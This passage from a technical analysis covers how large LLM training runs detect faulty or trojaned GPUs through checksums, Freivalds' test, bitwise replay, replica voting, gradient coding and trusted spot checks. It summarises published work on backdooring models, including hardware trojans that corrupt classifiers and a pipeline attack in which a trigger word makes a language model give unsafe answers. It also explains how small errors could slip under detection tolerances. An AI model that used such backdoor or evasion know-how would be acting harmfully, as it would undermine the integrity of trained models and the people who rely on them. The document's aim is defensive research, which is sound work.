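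For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. Multiplying *A* by the row sums of *B*, which are 11 and 15, gives the same totals, 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a fault turns the 22 into 26, the first row adds up to 45 instead of 41. The same check on columns gives 76 instead of 72 for the second column, so the two checks together locate the wrong entry.

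Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations, and the row check takes about 4*n*². For *n* = 4,096 the check adds about 0.05% to the arithmetic, although reading the matrices from memory again makes the real overhead larger.

Rounding is the main obstacle. Most training uses bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits, so a number between 1 and 2 can be off by up to 0.004. Across a row of 4,096 such numbers, the rounding errors partly cancel but still add up to about 0.14. A fault that changes one entry by 0.1 can't be told apart from this rounding error, and a threshold low enough to catch it would raise frequent false alarms.

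AEGIS, the software that Lei and colleagues ran on ByteDance's training jobs, avoids this by computing its checksum before the results are rounded. It can do so because modern matrix units read bfloat16 inputs but add up the partial products in 32-bit precision, and round only when they store the result. In tests with injected errors, the 32-bit checksum caught nearly all errors about as large as its own typical noise, whereas a checksum of the rounded values needed errors roughly 10,000 times larger. Every checksum detection that the team confirmed in production came from the 32-bit version.

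The check has four steps:

1. The GPU computes both sets of row sums during the multiplication.
2. If they differ by more than a threshold, the software saves the row of *A* with the largest discrepancy and the matching row of *C*. The weights, *B*, usually stay in memory anyway.
3. In idle time, such as a wait for the neighbouring pipeline stage, a GPU repeats the multiplication for that row and compares the result with the saved one bit for bit.
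4. If the two differ, AEGIS reports the GPU, and the job can restart from an earlier checkpoint.

The threshold adjusts itself, for example by doubling after an alarm and halving after a quiet period.

Attention can be checked by summing gradients. The attention weights for each token add up to 1, so when the backward pass splits a token's output gradient among the values, the parts must add up to the original gradient. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a gradient of 2 splits into 1.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If an error during this computation makes the weights add up to something else, the parts no longer add up to the original. This check misses a query that was already wrong before attention began, because the softmax still produces weights that add up to 1. Checks on the earlier matrix products have to catch that error.

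Checking every type of matrix multiplication slowed training by 2.35% on average in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs. In production, AEGIS computes checksums for only a random sample of operations, which reduces total overhead to 0.86%. AEGIS does not cover every operation, and the one faulty GPU it is known to have missed made its error outside the main Transformer layers.

Lei and colleagues built AEGIS to detect faulty chips, so the GPU under test can compute its own checksums. This works because the checksum and the product take different routes through the chip, so a defect is unlikely to make both wrong by the same amount. The confirmation in step 3 is weaker. If a GPU made the same mistake every time and also ran the replay, the two results would agree and the alarm would look like rounding noise. The team observed only intermittent faults, so this is unlikely in practice. AEGIS does not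 protect against a malicious chip, which could falsely report that the sums match.

### A random vector instead of a column of ones

The column of ones never changes, so an attacker can design errors that cancel. In the example above, replacing the product's rows with (18, 23) and (44, 49) makes all four entries wrong but leaves every row and column sum unchanged.

Freivalds' test, which Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed in the 1970s, replaces the ones with a random vector *r* and compares *Cr* with *A*(*Br*). Suppose each entry of *r* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For *r* = (1, −1), the altered product gives −5 and −5 instead of the correct −3 and −7, so the test catches the error. For *r* = (1, 1), the altered product passes, as before.

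In exact arithmetic, a wrong matrix product passes a single check with probability at most one half. If *C* − *AB* is not zero, some row has a non-zero entry in some column *j*. When all the signs in *r* except the *j*-th are fixed, changing the *j*-th sign changes that row's product with *r*, so the row's product can be zero for at most one of the two signs. With 20 independent vectors, the chance of missing an error is below one in a million, and at *n* = 4,096 the 20 checks take about 1% of the arithmetic of the multiplication.

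The guarantee holds only if the chip finishes *C* before anyone draws *r*. Another device must draw *r* and do the comparison, because a chip that does both can always report success. That device needs *A*, *B* and *C*. For *n* = 4,096, with 16-bit inputs and a 32-bit product, the three matrices total about 134 MB, and the multiplication takes a third of a millisecond at the speed Llama 3's GPUs sustained. Sending the matrices for every multiplication would need almost eight times the capacity of a GPU's 50 GB/s network link. Sending them for 1% of multiplications would use about 8% of the link.

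The checking device must also receive the same *C* that the training run uses. Otherwise, a malicious chip could send the checking device a correct copy and pass a corrupted one to the next layer. The chip that receives *C* for the next layer could report a fingerprint of it for comparison.

*Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) describes a related method for random faults. The method gives the rows and columns random signs, adds them in groups, and compares the totals. It works with a GPU vendor's own multiplication routine, which outside engineers cannot modify, by requesting the result in 32-bit precision and rounding it after the check. In tests on an NVIDIA H100, the check took 0.78 to 3.06 milliseconds, while the multiplications took 0.35 to 12.47 milliseconds. The operation count therefore understates the overhead, especially for small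 matrices.

They also injected errors into running multiplications and found that many changed the result by only 2% to 9% of a typical entry. Later additions hide an early error, so tests that flip bits in a finished product overstate how easy faults are to find.

Napolean and colleagues run both the random-sign check and the confirming recomputation on the GPU under test. They acknowledge that this would miss a permanent fault that corrupts the product and its recomputation in the same way. As with the robust rules, an attacker could also hide small errors, in this case below the rounding threshold, but that threshold is far smaller than the differences between honest gradients.

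### Running the same work twice

Repeating an operation and comparing the results doesn't rely on the operation's algebraic properties, so it works for any deterministic operation, but it doubles the arithmetic. Park, Kim and colleagues reduce this extra arithmetic in *SpareTrain* by using work that training already repeats.

Large runs often use activation recomputation, which saves memory by discarding activations after the forward pass and computing them again when the backward pass needs them. Because the forward pass already runs twice, comparing its two results takes almost no extra computation, and only the backward pass has to be repeated as a check. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token and a backward pass takes four. Training with recomputation therefore takes 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 operations, and repeating the backward pass raises the total to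 12, compared with 16 for repeating everything.

Park and colleagues then run the extra work when GPUs would otherwise be idle. On up to 32 GPUs, their system had 12% to 35% higher throughput than simple duplication and 3% to 14% overhead compared with unprotected training.

AEGIS also compares the two forward passes, but it doesn't duplicate the backward pass. It reduces an output to a short fingerprint by combining all its values with XOR, so changing a bit in one value changes the same bit of the fingerprint. Only the last result in a chain of operations needs a fingerprint, because an error earlier in the chain normally changes everything after it. This check found 12 of the 18 incidents at ByteDance, twice as many as the checksums and related warnings, probably because it covers more kinds of operation and the checksums ran on only a sample. It also caught a software bug that made the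 training code write data to the wrong place in memory.

A plain XOR fingerprint misses an error that flips the same bit in two values, so Xia and colleagues add a second fingerprint that depends on each value's position. They repeat only the computation of queries and keys, where errors do the most lasting damage. Elsewhere they use statistical checks, which take less computation. Their full system slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

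All three systems target random faults, and they usually repeat the work on the same chip. Xia and colleagues assume that a transient fault will not affect both runs identically. This assumption is reasonable for intermittent errors, but less so for the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues found to make errors on every range of inputs. If such a chip made the same mistake twice, the results would match and the check would miss the error. Repeating the work on a second chip would avoid this, but the software would have to send that chip the inputs. The second chip also could not do its own share of the training while it repeated the work.

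### Bitwise replay

Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter to find a faulty GPU after something has already gone wrong, such as a spike in the loss. It reruns the steps before the alarm, with the same model, data and settings:

1. The software divides the replicas into two equal halves and gives both halves the same text. With 128 replicas, each replica in one half would have a twin in the other.
2. It fingerprints the data that pass between pipeline stages and compares the twins. Healthy twins match bit for bit. This phase takes fewer than 100 steps and adds less than 4% to their running time.
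3. If two twins disagree, a third copy on spare machines shows which one is wrong. Engineers remove that replica and restart the job, normally within an hour.
4. Offline, the software reruns the suspect replica next to a healthy one and fingerprints every intermediate result. The first mismatch identifies the operation and the GPU.

The two phases differ because detailed checks are slow. In one test, fingerprinting the communication between GPUs added 4.3% to the running time, while fingerprinting every layer added 37% and fingerprinting every operation added 684%. The coarse checks caught 91% of injected faults, on average three steps after they occurred.

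Replay finds a fault only if the fault recurs. A fault that occurs in one step out of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing in 100 steps. Zheng and colleagues estimate that diagnosing such a fault with ordinary replay, where engineers watch the loss, would take about as much compute as training three complete models. Their offline phase therefore runs many repeats of the steps that triggered the alarm. The method also needs at least one healthy copy for comparison. If every copy fails in the same way, Zheng and colleagues fall back on machines they already trust.

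### Why replay needs deterministic training

Two healthy chips can get different answers from the same inputs if they add floating-point numbers in different orders, because the order affects rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

The order of additions in a training run can change for many reasons. A GPU may finish its parallel threads in a different sequence each time. If a network card fails, the communication library may choose a different route for the all-reduce, which changes the order in which gradients are added. Running the same job on fewer GPUs also changes the order. In one of ByteDance's tests, going from 128 GPUs to 64 shifted the loss by more than a faulty GPU did.

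Zheng and colleagues therefore fix these choices during normal training as well as during replay. They save the random seeds, make GPU operations add numbers in a set order, and keep the route of each all-reduce the same. Choices such as the order of the data are still random, but the software can reproduce them exactly. Step time changed by less than 0.01%, and debugging time fell by 70%.

A check can instead accept small differences, but no single tolerance suits every operation. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpGuard*, point out that a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a model's output scores but a sign of a serious bug when it appears in the loss. In one ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs, engineers spent five days looking for the cause of an abnormal gradient norm. It was a timing bug that changed a few rows of a weight matrix. When the loss first differed from that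 of a correct run, the gap was about 0.00001.

Zhou and colleagues compare fingerprints from two complete runs and report the first operation where the fingerprints differ. They control the harmless sources of variation but leave other differences visible, because an unexplained difference may be a bug. A mismatch is therefore evidence of an error, but not necessarily in the hardware, so engineers still have to find out whether the error recurs on a particular chip.

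### Voting among replicas

Wang proposes checking during training, without waiting for an alarm. SCOUT, which he describes in a single-author preprint from August 2026, compares each GPU with its counterparts in the other replicas. They normally process different text, so SCOUT gives them the same input for a short test:

1. Between two training steps, one GPU broadcasts a recorded input for one layer, along with the state of its random number generator.
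2. All the counterparts run the layer forward and backward on copies of the data, so the test does not alter the training run.
3. Each GPU reduces its results to a 64-bit signature and sends it to the others.
4. If more than half of the signatures agree, SCOUT flags every GPU with a different one.

GPUs that run the same computation can be checked by comparing their results, even when their shared input is wrong. If a faulty GPU broadcasts a damaged activation, the healthy GPUs still compute the same result from it. Comparing two GPUs can reveal a disagreement, but identifying the faulty one takes at least three.

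A single wrong bit changes the signature, but SCOUT compares only work that it repeats, so its vote does not cover a one-off fault in an ordinary training step. SCOUT can also scale the inputs up or down by a factor of ten to trigger faults that appear only for certain numbers.

Wang estimates that SCOUT adds an overhead of about *V*/(*IN*) when it tests *V* versions of the input on one of a model's *N* similar layers every *I* steps. Testing three versions every 20 steps on a 50-layer model would add 0.3%. The estimate assumes that each GPU works on all the layers. In Llama 3's pipeline, each GPU has about eight layers, so the same schedule could add up to 3/(20 × 8) = 1.9% if every GPU repeated its full share of a layer's work.

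The tests used at most 16 GPUs and faults that Wang injected in software. In one set of tests, SCOUT identified the faulty GPU in all 344 cases and raised no false alarm in 30 clean runs. Wang did not measure the overhead on a full training job.

A fault may damage the model before a test exposes it, so the latest checkpoint may be damaged too. SCOUT therefore also marks which checkpoints are safe to restore. For mixture-of-experts models, whose experts receive varying amounts of text, it accepts a checkpoint only after the GPUs have passed two complete rounds of tests in a row.

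Wang states that the vote is not Byzantine agreement. The vote assumes that faulty GPUs are a minority and that each one reports the signature of what it computed. A malicious chip could compute the test correctly and corrupt only the ordinary training steps, if its designer found a way to distinguish the test from those steps.

### Gradient coding

Voting can also check the training computation if several replicas process the same text. DRACO, which Lingjiao Chen, Hongyi Wang and colleagues published in 2018, gives each batch to 2*s* + 1 workers to tolerate *s* bad ones. Even if all *s* bad workers are assigned the same batch, *s* + 1 correct copies remain, and the majority gives the exact gradient.

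With 128 replicas and *s* = 1, the replicas form 42 groups of three, with two left over. The three replicas in each group compute the same gradient and vote on it, and the run averages the 42 winning gradients. The result is exactly what 42 healthy replicas would have produced. Voting blocks the small repeated shifts and the backdoors that defeat Krum and the trimmed mean, because a corrupted copy can win only if it matches an honest one bit for bit. DRACO was designed for adversaries and makes no assumption about how honest gradients are distributed.

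Unlike the other methods here, this method computes each gradient 2*s* + 1 times to tolerate *s* bad replicas, which means three times the computation for one bad replica and 25 times for twelve. Tolerating 62, the most that Krum can tolerate among 128 replicas, would require 125 replicas to process the same batch. The Wisconsin group proved that no scheme can recover the exact gradient with fewer copies when *s* workers return arbitrary values.

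We can use the earlier formula for progress per step to compare this with the median. When the noise in the average of 128 gradients has the same squared length as the gradient itself, averaging 42 gives about 49% of the progress of averaging all 128, and the median gives 78%. When the noise's squared length is a hundredth of the gradient's, the figures are 98% and 99%. Repeating work across replicas is therefore much less wasteful in a run with a very large batch.

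DETOX, a 2019 design from the same group, uses fewer copies. It takes a majority vote within each small group of workers, then combines the winning gradients with a robust rule. If 10% of replicas are bad and the groups of three form at random, about 3% of the groups have a bad majority, which a median can easily handle. Groups of three still triple the computation, and a few bad gradients can reach the robust rule.

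Replication also takes a lot of extra computation when used to survive crashes. *SPARe* (2026), a design for runs on more than 100,000 GPUs, reorders the work after failures so that its redundancy needs only two to three times the computation. In its simulations that was worthwhile because failures came so often that restarting from checkpoints made almost no progress. Wrong values are much rarer than such failures, so they would hardly justify a similar amount of extra computation.

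Like the sharded median, the vote is vulnerable to a faulty slice owner, which could return any result. The owner also has to compute each fingerprint itself from the data it receives, because a malicious replica could send the right fingerprint with the wrong gradient.

### Spot checks on independent hardware

Recomputing a random sample of the real training work takes much less hardware than recomputing all of it. Suppose an operator repeats a share *q* of all replica-steps, where a replica-step is one replica's work in one step, on separate and reliable machines. A corrupted replica-step escapes with probability 1 − *q*. If an attacker corrupts *k* of them and the choices are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

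1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

The table uses *q* = 1% and Llama 3's pace of about six seconds per step.

| Corrupted replica-steps | Chance of catching at least one | Duration if one replica errs at every step | Duration if it errs in one step out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 18% | 2 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| 100 | 63% | 10 minutes | 17 hours |
| 300 | 95% | 30 minutes | 50 hours |

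The formula counts corrupted steps across the whole cluster, so ten replicas that each corrupt 30 steps have the same 95% chance that at least one is caught as one replica that corrupts 300. Sampling works well against attacks made of small, repeated shifts, which need many steps to do harm. It would almost certainly miss a single very large gradient, but clipping each replica's gradient already limits its size.

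A spot check compares the reliable machine's result with the one the training run used, so unlike bitwise replay, it does not need the fault to happen again. Each replica must publish a fingerprint of its gradient before anyone chooses which replicas to check, as with the validators in the protocol by Gorbunov and colleagues.

This table compares the computation needed for checks inside a replica with that needed for the robust rules, for 128 replicas of 128 GPUs each. The figures for the robust rules include the training work they discard, and all figures exclude communication.

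| Method | Designed for | GPUs' worth of work, of 16,384 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT (estimate) | Random faults | about 50 to 300 | Faults that don't recur in a test |
| AEGIS, sampled | Random faults | about 140 | Operations outside the sample |
| AEGIS, all matrix products | Random faults | about 380 | Operations it does not cover |
| SpareTrain | Random faults | about 500 to 2,000 | Identical errors in both runs |
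| Spot checks, *q* = 1% | Either | about 160 | Brief corruption |
| Multi-Krum, one bad replica | Adversaries | about 130 | Errors the size of ordinary noise |
| Coordinate-wise median | Adversaries | about 6,000 | Small repeated shifts |
| Gradient coding, *s* = 1 | Adversaries | about 10,900 | Two bad replicas in one group |

The sampled checks in AEGIS are a strong choice for worn-out chips because they use about as much computation as Multi-Krum and also find the faulty GPU. Against an adversary, spot checks are the only low-computation option here that does not let through errors the size of ordinary noise, but they need independent hardware that can reproduce the result exactly.

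An operator can check a replica's computation by repeating it on a second chip. Another GPU of the same model, running the same software, can match the original bit for bit, but it may share the original's flaws. A different kind of chip is less likely to share them, but it rounds and orders its additions differently, so even correct results would not match exactly. The operator would have to accept small differences, which leaves an attacker some room to alter results, or make the second chip imitate the first one's arithmetic exactly, which could be very slow. Freivalds' test avoids the need for an exact match because it checks whether the returned matrix *C* is close to the product *AB* without reproducing the chip's rounding. A slower processor from a different supplier could run the test on a sample of products, provided the operator can get the matrices to it.

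## Do these defences help if every chip from one fab carries the same trojan?

Robust aggregation cannot remove a trojan that corrupts gradients on every chip at once, though it may limit one that affects only a few replicas at a time. A chip factory, or fab, prints all copies of a chip from one set of patterns, called masks, so a malicious change to the masks appears in every copy. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean need more than half of the replicas to be correct, and a shared trojan can make every replica wrong at once. Engineers call this common-mode failure, in which supposedly independent units fail in the same way for the same reason.

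Designers of safety-critical machines have long had to deal with shared faults. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recounts that the Space Shuttle's four primary computers all ran the same software, so one bug could have affected all four. The Shuttle therefore carried a fifth computer with independently written software.

Adding replicas does not reduce the risk from a trojan that every chip carries. If each replica has a 1% chance of being bad, independently of the others, the chance that at least half are bad is below one in a million with 8 replicas and practically zero with 128. If there is instead a one-in-1,000 chance that the shared chip design contains an active trojan, the chance that at least half are bad is at least one in 1,000, whether there are 8 replicas or 128.

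### When every chip is corrupt at the same step

If the trojan fires on every chip in the same step, all 128 replicas in the main Llama 3 layout return wrong gradients, so a rule has no correct one to choose. No rule that uses only the gradients can work once half of the workers are bad, and formal definitions of robustness exclude that case. *Fixing by Mixing*, for example, defines robustness only for bad fractions below 0.5.

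If a trojan adds the same vector *c* to every gradient, the output of most of these rules also shifts by exactly *c*. This is true of Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, both kinds of median and the trimmed mean, because they place their output according to how the gradients lie relative to one another. Suppose five workers would have sent 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and a trojan lowers each value by 1.5. Allowing for one bad worker, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean would all have returned 1.0, but they now return −0.5.

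Centred clipping only delays the change, because it limits how far each step's result can move from the previous one. With a starting value of 1.0 and a radius of 0.5, the same five corrupted values give 0.5 at the first step, then 0, −0.4 and finally −0.48, which is their plain average.

A real trojan would have difficulty steering training so precisely, because each chip sees only its own part of one replica, and a circuit small enough to escape notice has little capacity to compute which gradient direction would serve its designer. Crude corruption on every chip would raise the loss, and the developers would probably notice. A small, consistent bias is a more serious possibility, because the loss might still fall and no replica would look unusual.

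Comparing results bit for bit is no better than comparing gradients, because the answers match if every chip makes the same mistake on the same input. Wang acknowledges that SCOUT, which takes a majority vote on signatures of repeated work, cannot detect this. The vote can also flag the wrong chips. If 70 of 128 GPUs return the same wrong signature, SCOUT flags the 58 healthy ones, and an operator who trusted the result would remove them. With a 64–64 split, it flags none. Gradient coding has the same weakness, since three corrupted copies of a gradient can match.

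Some trojans would be detectable because they would not fire on every chip at once. *FINN-Tro* (2026), a study of trojans in accelerators that run trained models, includes designs that fire after a set number of uses. Chips that have been used different amounts would reach that number at different times, so a GPU that joined the cluster last week might return different gradients from one that has run for a year. In a new cluster where all the GPUs have done the same work, the trojans might fire almost together.

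When voting fails, Zheng and colleagues turn to the vendor's diagnostics and trusted machines. The diagnostics are a weak safeguard against a trojan, because they are meant to find defects and a trojan's designer would want the chip to pass. Health monitoring is unlikely to help either. Error counts, clock speeds and temperatures looked normal even on ByteDance's defective GPUs, whose faults weren't designed to escape detection.

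### When the trojan fires only on certain data

If every chip carries the trojan but it fires only when a particular pattern passes through the chip, the replicas' errors are still partly independent. Replicas process different text, so at any one step only those whose text produces the pattern return corrupted gradients.

If a fraction *r* of sequences contain the trigger, a Llama 3 replica, which processes 16 sequences per step, is affected in a given step with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁶.

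| Sequences with the trigger | Replicas affected per step, of 128 (average) | Honest majority? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002, or one replica every 490 steps | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | 19 | Yes |
| 1 in 24 | about 64 | Lost about half the time |
| 1 in 10 | 104 | No |

An honest majority only helps if the wrong gradients stand out, and one altered sequence may not change a replica's gradient much. If the noise in a replica's gradient has typical length *s*, the noise in a single sequence's gradient is about 4*s*, because averaging 16 sequences cuts the noise by a factor of four. A trojan that changes one sequence's gradient by 4*s* therefore moves the replica's gradient by 4*s*/16 = *s*/4. This raises its squared distance from an honest replica's gradient by about 3%, from 2*s*² to about 2.06*s*², which ordinary variation between replicas could easily hide.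 The trojan could do more damage by making one sequence's gradient enormous, but a robust rule would then reject the replica, and capping the gradient's length would also limit the harm.

Worker momentum, the usual remedy for small repeated shifts, can make matters worse here. Its proof assumes that the same workers stay bad, but shuffled text sends the trigger to different replicas at each step. In the row with 19 affected replicas, about 80% of replicas will have processed the trigger at least once in the ten or so steps that a momentum setting of 0.9 covers. Most of the averages that the server compares are then corrupted, even though only a minority of replicas are affected at each step. If each firing adds the same vector *c*, every replica's average drifts by about 0.15*c*, so none stands out. This hardly matters for triggers as rare as one sequence in 10,000, since only about two replicas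 in 128 would have processed one recently.

A rule that always rejects the affected replicas keeps the corruption out, but the model then learns nothing from the text that contains the trigger. No healthy chip has processed that text, so its correct gradient is missing from the comparison. Losing that text would matter little if the trigger were a random string of characters, and more if it were, say, a programming language.

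Bitwise replay does worse than robust aggregation against this kind of trojan if all the machines use the same chip. Replay runs the same text on two replicas, so both trojans fire or neither does, and the results match either way. To expose the trojan, the operator has to run the text on a trojan-free chip.

### When only part of the fleet is suspect

Suppose 6,528 of the 16,384 GPUs, about 40%, come from a suspect fab, and the trojan may fire on all of them at every step. One bad chip can corrupt its whole replica's gradient, so whether robust rules still work depends on how the operator distributes those GPUs among replicas.

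| Suspect GPUs | Placement | Replicas tainted, of 128 | Within Krum's limit of 62? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,528 (40%) | 51 replicas contain nothing else | 51 | Yes |
| 6,528 (40%) | 51 in every replica | 128 | No |
| 128 (0.8%) | All in one replica | 1 | Yes |
| 128 (0.8%) | One in every replica | 128 | No |

An operator should therefore keep each replica to one source. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes storage systems that follow a related principle, spreading copies of data across power supplies, racks and zones so that one local failure cannot destroy every copy. For training, the fab is another such boundary.

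Even within the limit, 51 bad replicas can do harm. With that many, the lower bound on the robustness coefficient is about 2, so for any rule there are inputs where the squared error is about twice the honest variance. If the bad replicas acted together, they could shift each entry of the median by roughly one standard deviation of the honest values, but this would need far more coordination than a simple circuit is likely to manage.

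If the operator knows which replicas are suspect, leaving them out is simpler. The average of the 77 remaining gradients is exact apart from sampling noise. The median of all 128 is at best about as precise as an average of 81, so including the suspect replicas would use 6,528 more GPUs for almost no gain and let the suspect chips influence the model. The operator would do better to use those GPUs for less sensitive work.

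Robust rules are more useful when the operator doesn't know which source is bad. The operator needs at least three sources to survive a trojan from any one, because with two, the larger supplies at least half of the replicas. Three sources could supply 43, 43 and 42 replicas, each below Krum's limit. Multi-Krum would have to allow for 43 bad replicas and discard a third of the gradients, or about 5,500 GPUs' worth of work, even if every chip were clean.

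Few developers could build a cluster from chips made in different companies' fabs. TSMC manufactures both NVIDIA's H100 and AMD's MI300X, so a cluster that combined the two would still depend on one company. The two chips use different masks, though, so someone inside TSMC would have to alter both sets to put a trojan in every chip. A mixed cluster also runs at the speed of its slowest replicas unless the operator gives those replicas less text, which would make their gradients noisier.

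Corruption can still enter after replicas are separated by source. Each GPU also combines and updates its own slice of the parameters, so 40% of the model would pass through suspect GPUs after aggregation. The operator could use only the GPUs in the 77 other replicas for this work. Each would then handle about 41 million parameters instead of 25 million, which takes little extra memory.

### Comparing chips of different designs

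Two chips from different designers and fabs are unlikely to carry the same trojan, but they may not be fully independent. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separately produced versions of a program could still fail together, and argues that engineers must therefore measure diversity instead of assuming it. Chip designers often license ready-made circuit blocks from other companies, and *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) includes the sellers of such blocks among those who could insert a trojan. If two rival chips used the same compromised block, both would carry its trojan.

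Robust rules need no adjustment for a mixed fleet, because rounding differences between chips are tiny compared with the differences between gradients computed from different text. The rounding differences do break bitwise replay, so the operator must decide how much disagreement to accept, and a trojan whose errors stay within that tolerance can go undetected.

Suppose two healthy chips of different designs return 0.50012 and 0.50009 for the same calculation, and the operator accepts differences up to 0.0001. A trojan could change the first result to 0.50018 and pass. This is the small-shift problem again, but the tolerance is much smaller because a comparison on identical text has to allow only for rounding, not sampling noise. In bfloat16, each rounding changes a value by at most about 0.4%, though the differences can grow over a long calculation.

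Differences that small can still cause harm. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, 2026) showed that an attacker can prepare a model that classifies a chosen input correctly on one type of NVIDIA GPU and wrongly on another. The attack moves the model's decision boundary so close to that input that the ordinary numerical difference between the two GPUs flips the answer. The chips in this work were sound and the attacker altered the model, so the result doesn't show that a chip could plant such a flaw during training.

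One line of research tries to make different chip designs produce identical results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has the trainer and an auditor use different GPUs, calculate in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits. The two chips' results differ only in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes the difference. Rounding fails when the values fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, just as 1.2499 and 1.2501 become 1.2 and 1.3 when rounded to one decimal place. To handle these cases, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

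A suspect chip could record whichever rounding direction suits its designer. The auditor can limit this by accepting a recorded direction only where its own result is also close to the rounding boundary, which restricts the trojan to a single rounding step in a small share of values. Keeping the records also takes a lot of storage, according to *Hawkeye* (2026).

*Hawkeye* avoids the need for these records by making a CPU imitate the GPU's arithmetic bit for bit. The operator only needs to know which type of GPU did the work. In tests on several GPU designs and number formats, the CPU exactly reproduced every product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Intel makes many of its server CPUs in its own fabs, so an operator could check a TSMC-made GPU against a CPU from another manufacturer and require an exact match.

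Recomputing these products on a CPU is slow. Each takes about 137 billion operations, so a server CPU that does a trillion operations a second would need about 0.14 seconds, roughly 400 times as long as one of the GPUs that trained Llama 3. Imitating another chip's rounding must make it slower still. Checking one product in 100,000 across the cluster would take at least 66 of these CPUs. If the whole run consisted of products of this size and the trojan corrupted one in a million, these checks would find a wrong product about every 35 minutes. *Hawkeye* reproduces only matrix multiplication, so a trojan in another operation would go undetected.

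### A small trusted set

An operator can also buy a few accelerators from an independent source and use them only for spot checks. Suppose this trusted set has 128 GPUs, enough to hold one copy of Llama 3 405B, and runs as fast as an ordinary replica. The operator could then use it to repeat the work of one of the 128 replicas at every step, for 0.8% more hardware.

The trusted set has to keep the weights from the start of each step until it has chosen a replica. In 32-bit numbers, they take up 1.62 TB, or 12.7 GB per trusted GPU. Saving every step's weights for a later audit would take about 23,000 TB a day, so the trusted set has to do most of its checks during training. It also needs the text each replica received, the random seeds and the order of communication. Even with all of these, its results may differ slightly, because chips of a different design cannot run identical low-level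 code.

Recomputing the gradient checks only the forward and backward passes. The trusted set must separately check a sample of the slices that suspect GPUs combined and updated. Each of these checks requires the 128 incoming versions of the slice, another 12.7 GB.

A short fingerprint of the gradient is enough only if the trusted set can reproduce the original bit for bit. Otherwise, the trusted set has to receive the whole gradient and measure the difference, because two nearly identical gradients have unrelated fingerprints. Receiving it takes each trusted GPU about a quarter of a second over a 50 GB/s link. As with Freivalds' test, the trusted set's copy must match what the chip sent to everyone else. A network switch from another supplier could ensure this by duplicating the traffic.

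The choice of replica must stay unpredictable until the gradient has left the suspect chips, so trusted machines have to make the random draw. This check takes place off the suspect chip, unlike SCOUT's tests, which a trojan might recognise.

Spot checks can expose a shared trojan that voting would miss, but rare triggers remain a problem. The usual spot-check formula applies to corrupted replica-steps. For a trigger that appears in a few sequences, we can count how often the trusted set would process one of those sequences. The table covers 54 days of training at one step every six seconds and assumes that the error exceeds the tolerance.

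| Sequences with the trigger | Firings in the whole run | Firings the trusted set recomputes (average) | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | about 1,600 | 12 | almost certain |
| 1 in 10 million | about 160 | 1.2 | 71% |
| 1 in 100 million | about 16 | 0.12 | 12% |

On average, the most common trigger in the table would first be detected after about four days and 128 firings. The operator could then return to a checkpoint from before the first firing, if later replay could establish when that was. A trojan that needs only 16 firings would probably complete them before being detected. It is unknown whether so few corrupted sequences, out of 1.6 billion, could change a model in a way useful to the attacker.

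### What researchers have built so far

Published trojans for AI hardware attack trained models as they run, and the networks in the demonstrations are small. Clements and Lao (2018) describe *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* as the first work on the subject. They simulated a malicious supplier who alters a chip containing a trained classifier of handwritten digits. Changing an average of 0.03% of the neurons in one layer was enough to make the classifier give a chosen answer to a chosen input without changing its answers on the test images. The attacker knew all the network's weights in advance. A fab that makes a general-purpose GPU can't know the weights of the models the GPU will train, because those models don't exist yet.

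Warnecke and colleagues dealt with that difficulty by designing a trojan that lies dormant until someone programs it after the chip is in use. They added it to a commercial Xilinx accelerator design and targeted a model that recognises traffic signs. When the model ran, the trojan replaced 30 of the model's parameters inside the accelerator, which made the system read a stop sign with a certain mark on it as a right-of-way sign. The stored model never changed, so inspecting it would not have revealed the attack. The trojan enlarged the accelerator's circuit by 0.24% and did not slow it down.

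The attack needs access to both the chip's supply chain and the working device, which Warnecke and colleagues think is within reach of large-scale adversaries such as states and multinational corporations. Going by the figures, the model has about 43,000 parameters, over nine million times fewer than Llama 3 405B.

Later work has made the attacks harder to detect, but they still don't target training. *HAMLOCK* (2025) splits a backdoor between a slightly altered model and a trojan in the chip, so the model behaves normally on clean hardware. The trojans in *FINN-Tro* target small models that recognise handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

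A trojan that acts during training would face different obstacles. The parameters change at every step, so a fixed set of substitute values would soon be out of date. Each chip holds only a small part of the model, and later training may undo an error. But if the trojan succeeded, its effect would remain in the finished weights, and the model would misbehave on any hardware.

The closest demonstrations in training do not use trojans. In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) injected faults into a neural network's activations during training, and could then calculate inputs that the finished network would misclassify without any further faults. In Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, several parties fine-tune a language model together, and a malicious participant alters the one pipeline stage it controls so that the model gives unsafe answers whenever a prompt contains a trigger word.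 Like a chip in the middle of a pipeline, this attacker has no access to the text. But the attacker has a whole computer and prepares the attack in advance on a copy of the model, which is far beyond what a hidden circuit could do.

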